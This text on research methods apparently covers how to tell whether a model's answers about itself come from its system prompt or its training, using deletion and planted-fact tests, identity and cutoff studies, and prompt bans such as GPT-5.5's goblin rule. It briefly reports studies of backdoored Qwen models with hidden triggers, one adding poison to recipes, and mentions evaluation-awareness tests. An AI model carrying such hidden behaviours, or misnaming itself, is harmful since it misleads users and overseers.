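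According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adding prompts, questions and repetitions can't average out the effect of choices held fixed throughout a study, such as the temperature or the scoring method. Researchers have to vary those choices, including the answer format, and report how the result changes. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared matched multiple-choice and written answers from seven open models, the two answers fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases.

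## Testing self-knowledge when the prompt supplies the facts

Unlike questions about values, many questions about the model itself can be checked against facts the developer knows, such as the model's name, its version, how recent its training data is and which tools it has. Correct answers alone don't show self-knowledge, because chat apps usually put these facts in the system prompt, and the model may be reading them there, as Fennick's assistant would read the price of a pan. A model has self-knowledge in the strict sense only if it can report a fact about itself that it learned in training and that nothing in its input supplies.

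The clearest case is Claude Opus 5, whose prompt includes a notice about the suspension of Fable 5. The notice covers events after the model's training cutoff, and Anthropic says Claude knows about them "only from this notice". A correct answer about the suspension is therefore no evidence of self-knowledge.

The list of current Claude models is a similar case. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) reproduces the July entry, which listed Fable 5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the newest models. By 30 October the prompt listed Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as well as Opus 5. Unless Anthropic retrained Opus 5 without renaming it, the same weights would have given different answers in July and November, each correct according to the prompt at the time.

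The source of a model's answer about its training cutoff is harder to trace, because the model could also have learned the date in training. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the end of June 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff, and Anthropic's documentation page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, gives the same month. "June 2026" is therefore the right answer, but in the app it may come from the prompt.

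Willison noticed in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4's prompt gave its cutoff as January 2025, while Anthropic's table of models gave March 2025 as the end of its training data. The dates may refer to different cutoffs, since the Fable 5.1 page lists a reliable cutoff and a training-data cutoff separately. Either way, if Opus 4 answered "January" in the app, it was probably repeating its prompt.

Willison also asked Opus 4 through the API what model it was. It replied that it was Claude, created by Anthropic, and gave no version. The chat app's prompt names the model as Claude Opus 4. This suggests that the model learned its family name and maker in training and needed the prompt for the version. But this was a single reply, and he didn't ask for the version, so a follow-up question might have produced it.

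### Listing the facts and sorting the questions

To separate the two sources of an answer, a researcher first lists every fact in the prompt that could answer a question about the model. For the July prompt of Opus 5, the list would begin like this:

| Fact in the prompt | A question it answers | Could training supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The selected model is Claude Opus 5 | Which model are you? | Yes, if Anthropic trained the model on its name |
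| Reliable knowledge ends in May 2026 | How recent is your knowledge? | Partly |
| The current date | What day is it? | No |
| Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June and restored it on 1 July | Was Fable 5 ever unavailable? | No |
| Safeguards may redirect Fable 5 queries to Opus 5 | Why is Opus 5 answering me? | Unlikely |
| Users can turn on web search and deep research | Which features can I turn on? | Partly |

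The researcher then sorts the test questions by whether the prompt answers them, counting those whose answers can be inferred from it. For example, the October prompt doesn't directly answer "Is there a newer Opus than you?", but the model can work it out from the list of products. If the test uses the chat app, questions about tools need their own group, because unpublished blocks like the one that seems to hold the end_conversation rules may answer them.

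Next, the researcher asks all the questions with the real prompt, without it, and with a version that contains false facts. The last two conditions usually require the API. Even through the API, the template or the provider may supply some of the answers, such as the current date. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) found the date in the templates of many open models.

A false fact planted in the prompt should replace the true one everywhere it appears. The name Opus 5, for example, is in the introduction, the list of products and the passage about redirected queries, so changing it in only one place would make the prompt contradict itself. The planted fact should also be one the model wouldn't give by chance. If the true cutoff is May 2026, a tester could plant "February 2026", which is plausible and easy to recognize in an answer.

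Suppose a researcher puts 20 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, to an invented model. The prompt answers 12 of them.

| Condition | Correct, 12 covered questions | Correct, 8 uncovered questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompt | 12 | 4 | 16 (80%) |
| No prompt | 3 | 4 | 7 (35%) |
| False facts planted | 1 | 4 | 5 (25%) |

When the researcher removes the prompt, the score falls from 80% to 35%, and the whole drop comes from questions the prompt covered. In the run with the real prompt, only the 8 uncovered questions test self-knowledge, and the model got half of them right. Someone who compared this model's 80% in its chat app with a rival's 35% through the API might conclude that this model has far better self-knowledge, although it also scores 35% without the prompt.

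Guessing would get about 3 of 12 questions right, so the run without the prompt provides no evidence that the model had learned the covered facts. Guessing would also get 4 or more of the 8 uncovered questions right about 11% of the time. The 95% interval around 4 out of 8 runs from 16% to 84%, so a real test needs many more uncovered questions.

Suppose that in the third condition the model gave the planted answer to 11 of the 12 covered questions and the true answer to the other one. This confirms that it was using the prompt, but it may still have learned the other 11 true answers in training, because a model that has learned its real name can still give the one in the prompt. The run without the prompt is the better test of that. If the model gives the same true answer to that last question in all three conditions, over several repetitions, training probably supplies it.

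### Finding questions the prompt doesn't answer

The best-known collection of such tests is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, and the researchers tested 16 models with it. Some questions are about facts concerning the model, which a chat app's prompt might well contain. Others test whether the model can recognize text it wrote or predict its own behavior, and a system prompt would rarely help with those. The scores are for models that have since been replaced, but the second kind of question is still useful.

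Behaviors that researchers deliberately train into a model allow an even cleaner test, because the answer exists only in the weights. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) used seven versions of the open model Qwen3-14B, each with a different implanted behavior. One switched to French when the message contained a rare marker, and another added a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. An eighth version had no hidden behavior and served as a control. The researchers asked questions that gave no hint of the answer, such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?"

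The models didn't report these behaviors by default, so the researchers trained a small add-on to the weights that makes a model describe what it learned. It produced correct reports for all seven behaviors. An earlier add-on, trained on a collection of other models, succeeded almost every time on some behaviors and never on others. Where it failed, it described a wrong behavior more than 95% of the time. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false descriptions.

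This is good evidence that the information was in the weights, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge in the everyday sense, because the researchers built each add-on from the model's own training data and internal activity. They also trained it on answers that already began "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual", which presupposes that there is something to report, so the control model is essential. Kutsyk and Zieliński summarize earlier research finding that some models can describe their trained habits without any add-on, but that this ability is severely limited when a narrow trigger hides the habit.

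### Planted names

The most thorough test with false facts is about names, in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* by Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025). They first found a difference between the chat app and the API. They gave GPT-4o a list of words and asked it to write one of two names, such as GPT or Claude, after each. In the chat app, it matched its own name with good words and the rival's with bad ones about 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, with no system prompt, the figures were 51% and 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

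The researchers suspected that the API version lacked the line telling the model it was ChatGPT. When they added one line with its name to the system prompt, the preference came back, at 91% against Claude and 94% against Gemini. This shows that such a line would be enough to cause the preference, but it doesn't prove that the line is the cause in the app, where other things differ too.

The researchers then told each model that it was the rival model. To check which name the model treated as its own, they tested whether its answers linked a name with words like "I" and "mine" or with words like "they" and "them". The table shows how often the answers linked the model's real name with the "I" and "mine" group, in 240 queries per condition.

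| Model and rival | Told its real name | Told the rival's name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini | 98.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o, Claude | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT | 81.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude | 76.9% | 4.3% |

Both models mostly adopted whatever name the prompt gave them, but Gemini's answers were split almost evenly when the prompt called it ChatGPT. A firmly trained identity probably doesn't explain this, since Gemini readily identified as Claude.

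When the prompt changed a model's name, its preference for good words shifted to the new name. GPT-4o favored its real name in less than 1% of its answers once the prompt called it Gemini or Claude. The models even favored Kingo, a made-up model, when told that they were Kingo. GPT-4o seems to have learned a general tendency to favor whichever name the prompt assigns, which is a conditional behavior. A test that used only the chat app would have suggested that it had learned to favor ChatGPT specifically.

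Lehr and colleagues argue that the models were doing more than playing a role. The better evidence for this is that both models also preferred "me" to "not me" without any system prompt, when no one had given them a role. The reason Lehr and colleagues give is that telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly weakened the effect. This is weaker evidence because the instruction left the assigned name in place, and a model can play an unbiased ChatGPT.

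A model name planted in the prompt can also affect other measurements. GPT-4o rated a job candidate who had praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who had praised Gemini at 4.98. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12, respectively. The differences are small but consistent, and a study of fairness in hiring could detect them without the researchers considering the name in the prompt as a cause.

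When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash questions like "Which version of Claude are you?" through the API, both models described themselves as Claude 2.0. This is one of the study's more striking results, but it is less informative than it looks because the questions contained the name, just as a system prompt would have. A fair test of identity has to keep the answer out of both the system prompt and the user's message.

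### What a false self-identification reveals

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked the identity question indirectly, for example inside a story or a picture. They tested 16 models, mostly with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", and held ten conversations for each of up to twelve prompts. If a model dodged the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-ups.

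Models directly claimed a false identity in 0% to 82% of conversations, with MiniMax-M2.5 at the top of that range. Newer versions in the same family had lower rates, falling from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6 and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Because the generic prompt names no model, these errors are better evidence about training than the same answers would be in a chat app. But the researchers wrote the prompts to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't predict how often a user who simply asks would get a wrong name.

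A near-zero rate of false claims doesn't show that a model knows its name. The rate is the number of false claims divided by the number of all conversations, including those in which the model avoided the question, so a model that never says who it is would score as well as one that always answers correctly.

Krishna and Jain connect false identities to distillation, which trains one model on the output of another. That is possible, but a model could also learn a false identity from ordinary web pages that quote ChatGPT or Claude, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

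The answer key can also be wrong. Safeguards can pass a query meant for Fable 5 to Opus 5, so a researcher who selected Fable in the menu might mark the true answer "I am Claude Opus 5" as a mistake. Users can also switch models mid-conversation, and the new model's context then includes messages in which the old one gave its name. Starting a new chat for each question avoids this second problem.

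It helps to identify the model without asking it what it is. *Forty Questions* (2026) does this by comparing a model's one-word answers with stored profiles of 94 models, all recorded without a system prompt. In one test, 14 models answered 31 questions four times each. The method identified the right model every time when there was no system prompt, 94% of the time under "You are a helpful assistant." and 91% of the time when the prompt introduced the model as "Ava, a friendly assistant". So a new name changes what a model calls itself much more easily than it changes the answers that identify it. But these prompts were one sentence long, and a chat app's prompt of several thousand words might make a model harder to identify. The method also can't identify a model that has no profile.

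### Stated, claimed and measured cutoffs

A training cutoff allows a stricter test than a name does, because researchers can check the model's knowledge of each month. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, to find out whether a model asked to "predict" a past price or interest rate had already learned the outcome.

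One item is about US inflation in June 2023. In the first version, the model picks one of four values. In the second, each value appears twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value", so the model has to choose an answer and a claim together. The third version asks for a prediction, with the same kind of paired options. The last adds a false date, telling the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer as it would have on that day. When measuring accuracy, the researchers left out numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. Guessing would give about 27% on the remaining items.

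GPT-5 answered 76% of these facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. Among the facts it said it didn't know, it chose the right value 75% of the time for those from its training period and 33% of the time for later ones, so its "I don't know" was a poor guide to what it had learned. Part of the gap may come from how it interpreted "know", since picking a value from four options is easier than recalling it unaided, and a cautious model might claim to know only the values it could recall.

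Llama-3.3-70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance on data from after mid-2021, but it claimed to know data up to early 2023. Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023, and the chat template for some Llama models includes that date. Such a model can give the official cutoff correctly by reading it there, even if it remembers almost nothing specific from the preceding two years. The test covered only economic data, so Llama-3.3-70B may know more about other events of 2022.

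*LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models may state a cutoff that is too early and still invent events from long after their training ended. It also finds that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used data from different periods. Any single date is therefore an imprecise standard for checking what these models say about their cutoff.

### When the prompt hides what a model knows

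In every case so far where the prompt supplies a fact, it makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. A prompt can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is, by leading it to deny or withhold something it learned in training.

The false date in the economic test did this. When Qian and colleagues added it to the request for a prediction, GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. It was arguably doing as it was told, since nobody on 31 May 2023 could have known the inflation rate for June. But anyone who took the answers at face value would conclude that the model was making real forecasts. (If OpenAI's API also supplied the actual date, as it has done for GPT-5, the model had two dates to choose from and went by the false one.)

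Product prompts contain similar instructions. Fable 5.1's prompt tells it to say that it doesn't know when someone asks about message limits, prices or how to do something in the app, and to refer them to Anthropic's support site. A model that gives this reply is following its instructions, so a test shouldn't score the reply as ignorance. The rule is sensible because these details change and a model may make them up. If a researcher removes the instruction and the model starts giving prices, the researcher still has to check them against the true prices, because a model can give prices without knowing them.

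A cutoff date in the prompt can have the same effect. Opus 4's training data apparently ran two months past the January 2025 date in its prompt, and the prompt included an instruction neither to agree with nor to deny claims about later events. Willison guessed that Anthropic chose the earlier date so that Claude wouldn't answer confidently from incomplete information. A researcher could have measured the cutoff line's effect by asking the model through the API about events of February and March 2025, with the line, without it, and with the date changed to March. More correct answers without the line would have meant that it was keeping the model from using what it knew.

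Scoring should distinguish correct answers, incorrect answers, "I don't know", and referrals to another source. If removing an instruction from the prompt makes the last two rarer, a rise in correct answers means the instruction was suppressing knowledge, while a rise in incorrect answers means it was preventing made-up answers.

### When reading the prompt is the ability of interest

For some purposes it doesn't matter that an answer came from the prompt. No model can learn today's date in training, so it can only give the right date by using the prompt. A customer who asks Fennick's assistant whether it can track an order needs an answer based on the tools the shop has connected, not on what the model learned in training.

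A test of this ability should score the planted answer as correct. In the invented example, when the prompt contained false facts, the model would get 11 out of 12 on the questions the prompt covered, compared with 1 out of 12 on a test of self-knowledge. Results from the real prompt can't distinguish this ability from self-knowledge, because reading the prompt and remembering the facts lead to the same answer.

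Safety researchers are particularly interested in models that can tell from their input whether they are in a test or in real use, which was one of the tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset. The model has to infer the answer from the prompt, so removing the prompt would remove the task. Researchers should still check that the prompt doesn't state the answer outright.

The same check applies to questions about where a model learned something. The system prompt's notice about the suspension of Fable 5 includes the explanation that Opus 5 knows about it from the prompt and not from training, so Opus 5 could give that explanation by repeating the notice. To test whether Opus 5 can draw the distinction itself, a researcher would have to delete the explanation, leave the dates in place and ask again how it knows about the suspension.

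## Reading instructions as evidence of trained quirks

Models often can't describe the habits they acquired in training, but their system prompts may reveal some of them. Developers seldom forbid something that no model has done, so a prohibition is evidence that the model, or an earlier version of it, has shown the tendency. Willison made this argument in May 2025, comparing system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they warn against. He wrote that a prompt can often be read as a list of "the things the model used to do before it was told not to". For example, the Claude 4 prompt had several instructions against lists, which he took as a hint that language models have a strong tendency to answer with lists.

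### Short-term fixes

In 2025, Drew Breunig made a more specific version of the argument, comparing some instructions to hotfixes, quick patches programmers apply before they have time for a proper repair. In his account, a developer notices a fault too late to train it away and works around it by adding a line to the prompt. Training then removes the fault from the next model, and the developer deletes the line.

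The system prompt for Claude 3.7 told it to number each letter when counting letters. Breunig found that this instruction and all the other fixes he had identified were gone from the Claude 4 prompt, yet Claude 4 could still count the Rs in "strawberry". He concluded that post-training had almost certainly replaced the fixes. Willison also got the right count from Claude Sonnet 4, both in the app and through the API without a system prompt, so the model didn't seem to need the instruction.

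Another deleted line had told Claude to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before answering, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Willison gave Sonnet 4 an altered riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy. The original works because people don't expect the surgeon to be the boy's mother, but this version states that the surgeon is his father. In both the app and the API, the model answered that the boy must have two fathers. Restoring the old instruction helped only after a lot of further prodding. Willison's few informal attempts show that Anthropic had dropped a fix while the fault remained, perhaps because the fix didn't work.

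The system prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included a line stating that Donald Trump was president. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied it, because its training data ended too early and contained many corrections of Trump's false claim to have won in 2020. Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7, which no longer needed it because its reliable knowledge extends to January 2026.

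Anthropic has also confirmed that it repairs trained weaknesses through system prompts. In its assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that the models had become worse in some respects at responding to users who discuss suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the Claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with such problems. The June prompt for Fable 5 (*Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5*, 2026, the Russian edition of Anthropic's page) has detailed rules on the subject, including one that forbids suggesting ice cubes or rubber bands as substitutes for self-harm. That rule could equally be a general precaution or part of the repair.

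### The goblins in GPT-5.5

The best-documented case began in April 2026, when readers of Codex's source code noticed that the instructions for GPT-5.5 included an odd rule twice: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless the user's request clearly made them relevant.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* considered whether the words were canaries, which developers plant in a prompt to detect attacks, but suggested that canaries would be more random. Better evidence came from Barron Roth, a Google employee, who posted what looked like chat logs from agents running on GPT-5.5. At least one agent had used the word "goblin" several times in a day, apparently to mean something like "thingy". Nick Pash, who works on Codex, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban. His reply confirmed the habit, but it didn't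 establish where the habit came from, because Roth's agents had their own prompts.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gave the explanation. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which OpenAI didn't find alarming at the time. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced many of the mentions to users who had chosen ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The system prompt for that personality described a playful, nerdy mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. The passages OpenAI quotes from it don't mention goblins.

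**Where the goblins appeared.** The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The rate of mentions per response was therefore about 78 times as high with that personality as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

A general internet fashion is unlikely to have caused a gap this large, because it would have affected all the personalities. But the figure doesn't show whether the prompt or the training was responsible. The model might have been improvising on the word "playful", or it might have learned to mention goblins whenever it received this prompt. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. The remaining third of the mentions doesn't prove that the habit had spread, since some users ask about goblins.

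During reinforcement learning, OpenAI compared outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Users' choice of topics can't explain the difference in scores, because the tasks were the same.

The figure counts datasets and doesn't give the size of the bonus. The reward may have favored outputs with goblins because they were also more playful in other ways. Either way, training was making goblins more likely under the Nerdy prompt.

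OpenAI also tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the Nerdy reward applied only when the prompt was present. If the model had merely been following a request for playfulness, the rate without the prompt should have stayed flat. This is the strongest evidence that the habit was in the weights and no longer depended on the prompt that had produced it. A habit that training rewards under one prompt can spread to others, especially if the developer reuses the model's outputs as training data. The two rates can still be far apart after similar proportional increases. If both tripled, for example, one might go from 5% to 15% and the other from 0.05% to 0.15%.

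The released models fit this explanation. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often, so its habit still depended largely on the prompt. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

The ban names the same six creatures that OpenAI identified. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and then identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and the ban doesn't include frogs. The ban was a stopgap, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

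All these figures come from OpenAI's private data, so outsiders can't recalculate them. They can test the ban, though, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without it. The command reads the stored instructions for GPT-5.5, drops every line containing the word "goblins", and launches Codex with the rest. OpenAI offered it to people who enjoy the creatures and did not report how often they appear with and without the lines. A researcher can measure that with a deletion test:

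1. Save the original and shortened instructions and compare them, to make sure that the command removed only the two bans.
2. Give both versions the same coding tasks, none of which involve animals or folklore, and alternate between the versions.
3. Count the replies that mention any of the six creatures. Check each one by hand, since "troll" can also refer to a person on the internet.
4. Add a third version as a control, in which a ban on something irrelevant, such as fruit, replaces each goblin ban.

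Detecting a rare habit requires many replies. If a researcher finds no mention of goblins in 100 independent replies, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 1,000 replies, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

If the model mentions the creatures only when the bans are removed, the bans were suppressing a habit. The habit could still be a response to the rest of the Codex prompt, which gives the agent a personality (OpenAI calls Codex "quite nerdy"). Running the same tasks through the API, with no system prompt and then with several plain ones, would show how far the habit extends beyond the Codex prompt.

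### Why some bans reveal more than others

The goblin ban is an easy case because hardly anyone would write it without a goblin problem. A ban's value as evidence depends on how much more likely a developer is to write it for a model with the habit than for one without it. In terms of odds,

odds(habit | ban) = odds(habit) × *P*(ban | habit) / *P*(ban | no habit)

Suppose one model in a thousand talks about goblins without reason, and developers would write a ban for 30% of those models and for one in a million of the others. Seeing the ban then raises the probability that a model has the habit from 0.1% to about 99.7%. By contrast, nearly every developer would write a rule against helping people build weapons, whether or not its model had ever given such help, so that rule is almost no evidence about the model. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but the comparison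 shows why strange and specific bans are the most informative.

A ban is stronger evidence of a trained quirk if the model does the forbidden thing unprompted, as GPT-5.5 did when it brought up goblins. A ban on something users request may show only that the model would otherwise help and the developer doesn't want it to.

### The ban on song lyrics

Claude's instructions on song lyrics are of this second kind. The published prompt for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, forbids reproducing lyrics, poems and passages from books and articles, in whole or in part. The ban also covers choruses, melodies written out note by note, and lines that a user pastes in and calls their own song. Works first published before 1929 are exempt. Fable 5's published prompt from June had no such rule.

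The timing supports Willison's suggestion that the ban was a response to a lawsuit. On the date of the new prompt, Hong (2026) reported in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music had sued the company. They accuse Anthropic of taking lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and licensed lyric sites, and say that Claude can reproduce copyrighted lyrics. They seek up to $150,000 for each song that Anthropic willfully infringed. The complaint about sheet music would also explain why the ban covers melodies.

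But the legal pressure began long before the new rule. Hong counts five music-copyright suits against Anthropic, the first from October 2023. Gizmodo reported on an earlier agreement to stop Claude from producing copyrighted lyrics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Must Face Claims Over Users’ Song-Lyric Infringement* (2025) reports that a judge ruled in October 2025 that Anthropic must face claims that it knew its users were infringing lyrics through Claude.

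The rule wasn't entirely new either. The leaked Claude 4 prompt that Willison examined in May 2025 already had a rule against quoting song lyrics in any form. It included an example in which a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a birthday party and Claude offers an original poem about an ice princess instead. *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Sankrityayan, July 2026) described a similar rule in the leaked Fable 5 prompt. Both bans were in the instructions for web search, which Anthropic may leave out when search is off. In September, Anthropic may therefore have expanded an old rule and moved it to a part of the prompt that also covers chats without search.

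The new section also forbids drawing known characters, logos and album covers, which the music publishers' suit isn't about. Willison guessed instead that Fable may have become good enough at drawing with code for copied images to be a problem. If the lawsuit were the whole explanation, the same rule should have appeared in the prompts of Anthropic's other models, since the company would presumably be just as liable for their output. But the refusal rules in the November prompt for Opus 5 don't mention lyrics. Opus 5 may get its rule from an unpublished block, or from the "ip_reminder" that Anthropic can insert during a chat, whose name suggests intellectual property.

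The lawsuit may well have influenced when Anthropic published the longer rule, but Anthropic hasn't said so, and Willison only suspected a link. The ban suggests that Claude can recall some lyrics and would sometimes provide them on request, but it doesn't show that Claude would do so unprompted. Anthropic may have included the clause about users who paste in lines one at a time because it had seen this trick work or expected it to.

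### The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly"

The ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" is closer to the goblin case. No law discourages these words, users rarely ask for them, and it is hard to see why anyone would forbid them unless Claude overused them. The reason given in the Fable 5.1 prompt is that such words "come off as disingenuous" in a model that is honest by default.

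Breunig calls this instruction a good example of a hotfix. He thinks either the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or someone at Anthropic reported it too late. The second possibility is less convincing, because Anthropic had already banned the same words for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about seven months before Fable 5.1 came out. It dropped the ban for Opus 4.7 and restored it for Opus 5 in July.

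The table compares four published prompts. The one for Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026).

| Published prompt | Bans "genuinely" and "honestly" | Bans song lyrics |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | No | No |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.7, 9 November 2026 | No | No |
| Opus 5, 9 November 2026 | Yes | Not in its refusal rules |

Somebody put the ban back after it had been removed, so it isn't there just because nobody deleted it. That doesn't show they had measured the habit in Fable 5.1, because Anthropic may have copied a whole set of style rules between the Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts. The banned words are the same three as in February, and the two prompts share other sentences on style, such as a request for "focused, brief, and concise" responses.

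There is more evidence for Opus 5, whose prompt by November also told Claude to avoid the phrases "worth noting" and "honest caveat", asides between dashes, and "not X, but Y" sentences. It would be odd to forbid a phrase as specific as "honest caveat" if the model didn't use it. The list makes it likely that Opus 5 has a trained habit, and plausible that Fable 5.1 has a related one.

The prompt itself could also contribute to a quirk. The Fable 5.1 prompt forbids "genuinely" but uses the word in its instructions on crisis services, where it tells Claude to acknowledge a bad experience "proportionately and genuinely". One occurrence in a long text probably has little effect, but a researcher can easily replace the word and test whether that matters.

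### Other reasons for an instruction

A trained quirk is only one of several reasons why an instruction might be in a prompt.

| Reason | Evidence that would support it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Trained quirk | The behavior appears unrequested and becomes more common without the line | Goblins in Codex |
| Legal risk | The rule follows a lawsuit or new law and applies to several models | Song lyrics |
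| Product design | The developer gives a reason based on users' experience | No formatting in emotional chats |
| Precaution | The rule forbids serious harm, and most developers have a similar one | Weapons |
| Text from an older model | The wording matches an earlier prompt, and deleting it changes nothing | Word ban in Fable 5.1 |
| Side effect of the prompt | The behavior disappears when a different part of the prompt does | Mentioning election results |

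The last example comes from the Claude 4 prompt, which stated who had won the 2024 presidential election and then told Claude not to mention this unless it was relevant. Willison explained that models tend to talk about whatever is in their system prompt. Claude's tendency to volunteer the election result would come from the prompt's own statement of it, so the instruction is poor evidence of a trained interest in elections.

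Breunig suspects a similar side effect in Fable 5. Its prompt discouraged bullet points without explaining why, which he thinks partly caused the model to write "bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", cramming curt points into dense paragraphs. Anthropic relaxed the rule for Fable 5.1. Opus 5's prompt later asked for direct sentences in place of "compressed or clever phrasing". An earlier instruction may have helped cause the habit this request addresses, though a reader could take the request as evidence that the habit came from training.

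An instruction can also have several reasons at once. Fable 5.1's prompt added a rule that Claude must not tell anyone that self-harm works or helps. This rule may be both a precaution and a response to a habit. Breunig assumes that Anthropic also trains the model on such cases, and sees the rule as an extra nudge against a trained tendency to please people.

### From an instruction to a finding

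An instruction suggests what to test. Getting from there to a finding about the model takes four steps, which the word ban can illustrate.

1. **Date it.** Find the first prompt that contains the instruction, and check whether it disappeared and came back. Look for the same rule in leaked prompts, which may have had it earlier. For the word ban, the dates make a late report unlikely and suggest copying as a possible explanation.
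2. **Compare models.** Find out which other models from the same developer have the instruction. This shows where to look for the habit. Opus 4.7 is a useful comparison because Anthropic updated its prompt in October and November 2026 without restoring the ban.
3. **Delete it.** Send the same questions to Fable 5.1 through the API, once with the full published prompt and once without the two sentences of the ban. Do the same with Opus 4.7, adding the sentences to one copy of the same prompt and leaving them out of the other. Adjust the model's name in the prompt so that it is correct for each.
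4. **Measure.** Count the replies that contain any of the three words, excluding those that quote the user. Count "truly", "really" and "to be frank" as well, because a model might replace a forbidden word with a similar one.

Suppose a banned word appears in 30% of Fable 5.1's replies when the ban is removed from the prompt and 4% when it is included, compared with 5% and 3% for Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 would then have a habit that Opus 4.7 mostly lacks, and the ban would be suppressing it. If Fable 5.1's rate were 4% in both conditions, the ban would probably be a leftover or a precaution. If the rate were 30% in both, the habit would be real but the ban ineffective. Reading the prompt alone would not distinguish these three cases.

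The result would apply to Fable 5.1 under this prompt. To call the habit a trained disposition, the researcher would have to repeat the measurement under other prompts that don't mention word choice.

### Why a missing instruction proves nothing

A prompt that doesn't forbid a habit isn't good evidence that the model lacks it, because the rule could be missing for many other reasons. The available text may be incomplete, since Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models. For example, Fable 5's published prompt doesn't mention lyrics, but according to Sankrityayan its leaked prompt forbids them. Filters and inserted reminders can also restrict a model without appearing in its system prompt.

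Developers may also not have noticed a habit, may not mind it, or may even like it when users would consider it a fault. OpenAI measured the rise in goblin mentions in November 2025, but the first ban it describes came months later, during tests of GPT-5.5.

A deleted instruction is just as ambiguous. Anthropic dropped the puzzle instruction while Sonnet 4 still failed the altered riddle. Fable 5's prompt told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out or encourage them to keep talking, and Fable 5.1's prompt doesn't. Breunig suggested that the rule may have made Claude end conversations too abruptly or reduced how much people used the product. Training might also have made the rule unnecessary. The published prompt for Fable 5.1 still tells Claude not to ask people to stay once they want to leave, so Anthropic hadn't given up on the aim altogether. A researcher would have to measure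 Fable 5.1's behavior in conversations to learn whether it encourages dependence.

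## Handling behavior that was trained under a prompt

OpenAI's training rewarded talk of goblins under one personality prompt, and the habit then spread to answers without that prompt. Because the prompt was part of the training, the habit can't be attributed to just one or the other. A deletion test can measure how a prompt affects the finished model, but not how it affected the weights during training. Developers also use prompts in training, sometimes to make a behavior permanent and sometimes to keep it out of ordinary use.

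### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to act without a prompt as it did with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) proposed it because a long prompt takes up some of the limited text a model can read and wastes computing time. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), the prompt Askell and colleagues used consisted of fourteen sample conversations with a well-behaved assistant. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to detailed task instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

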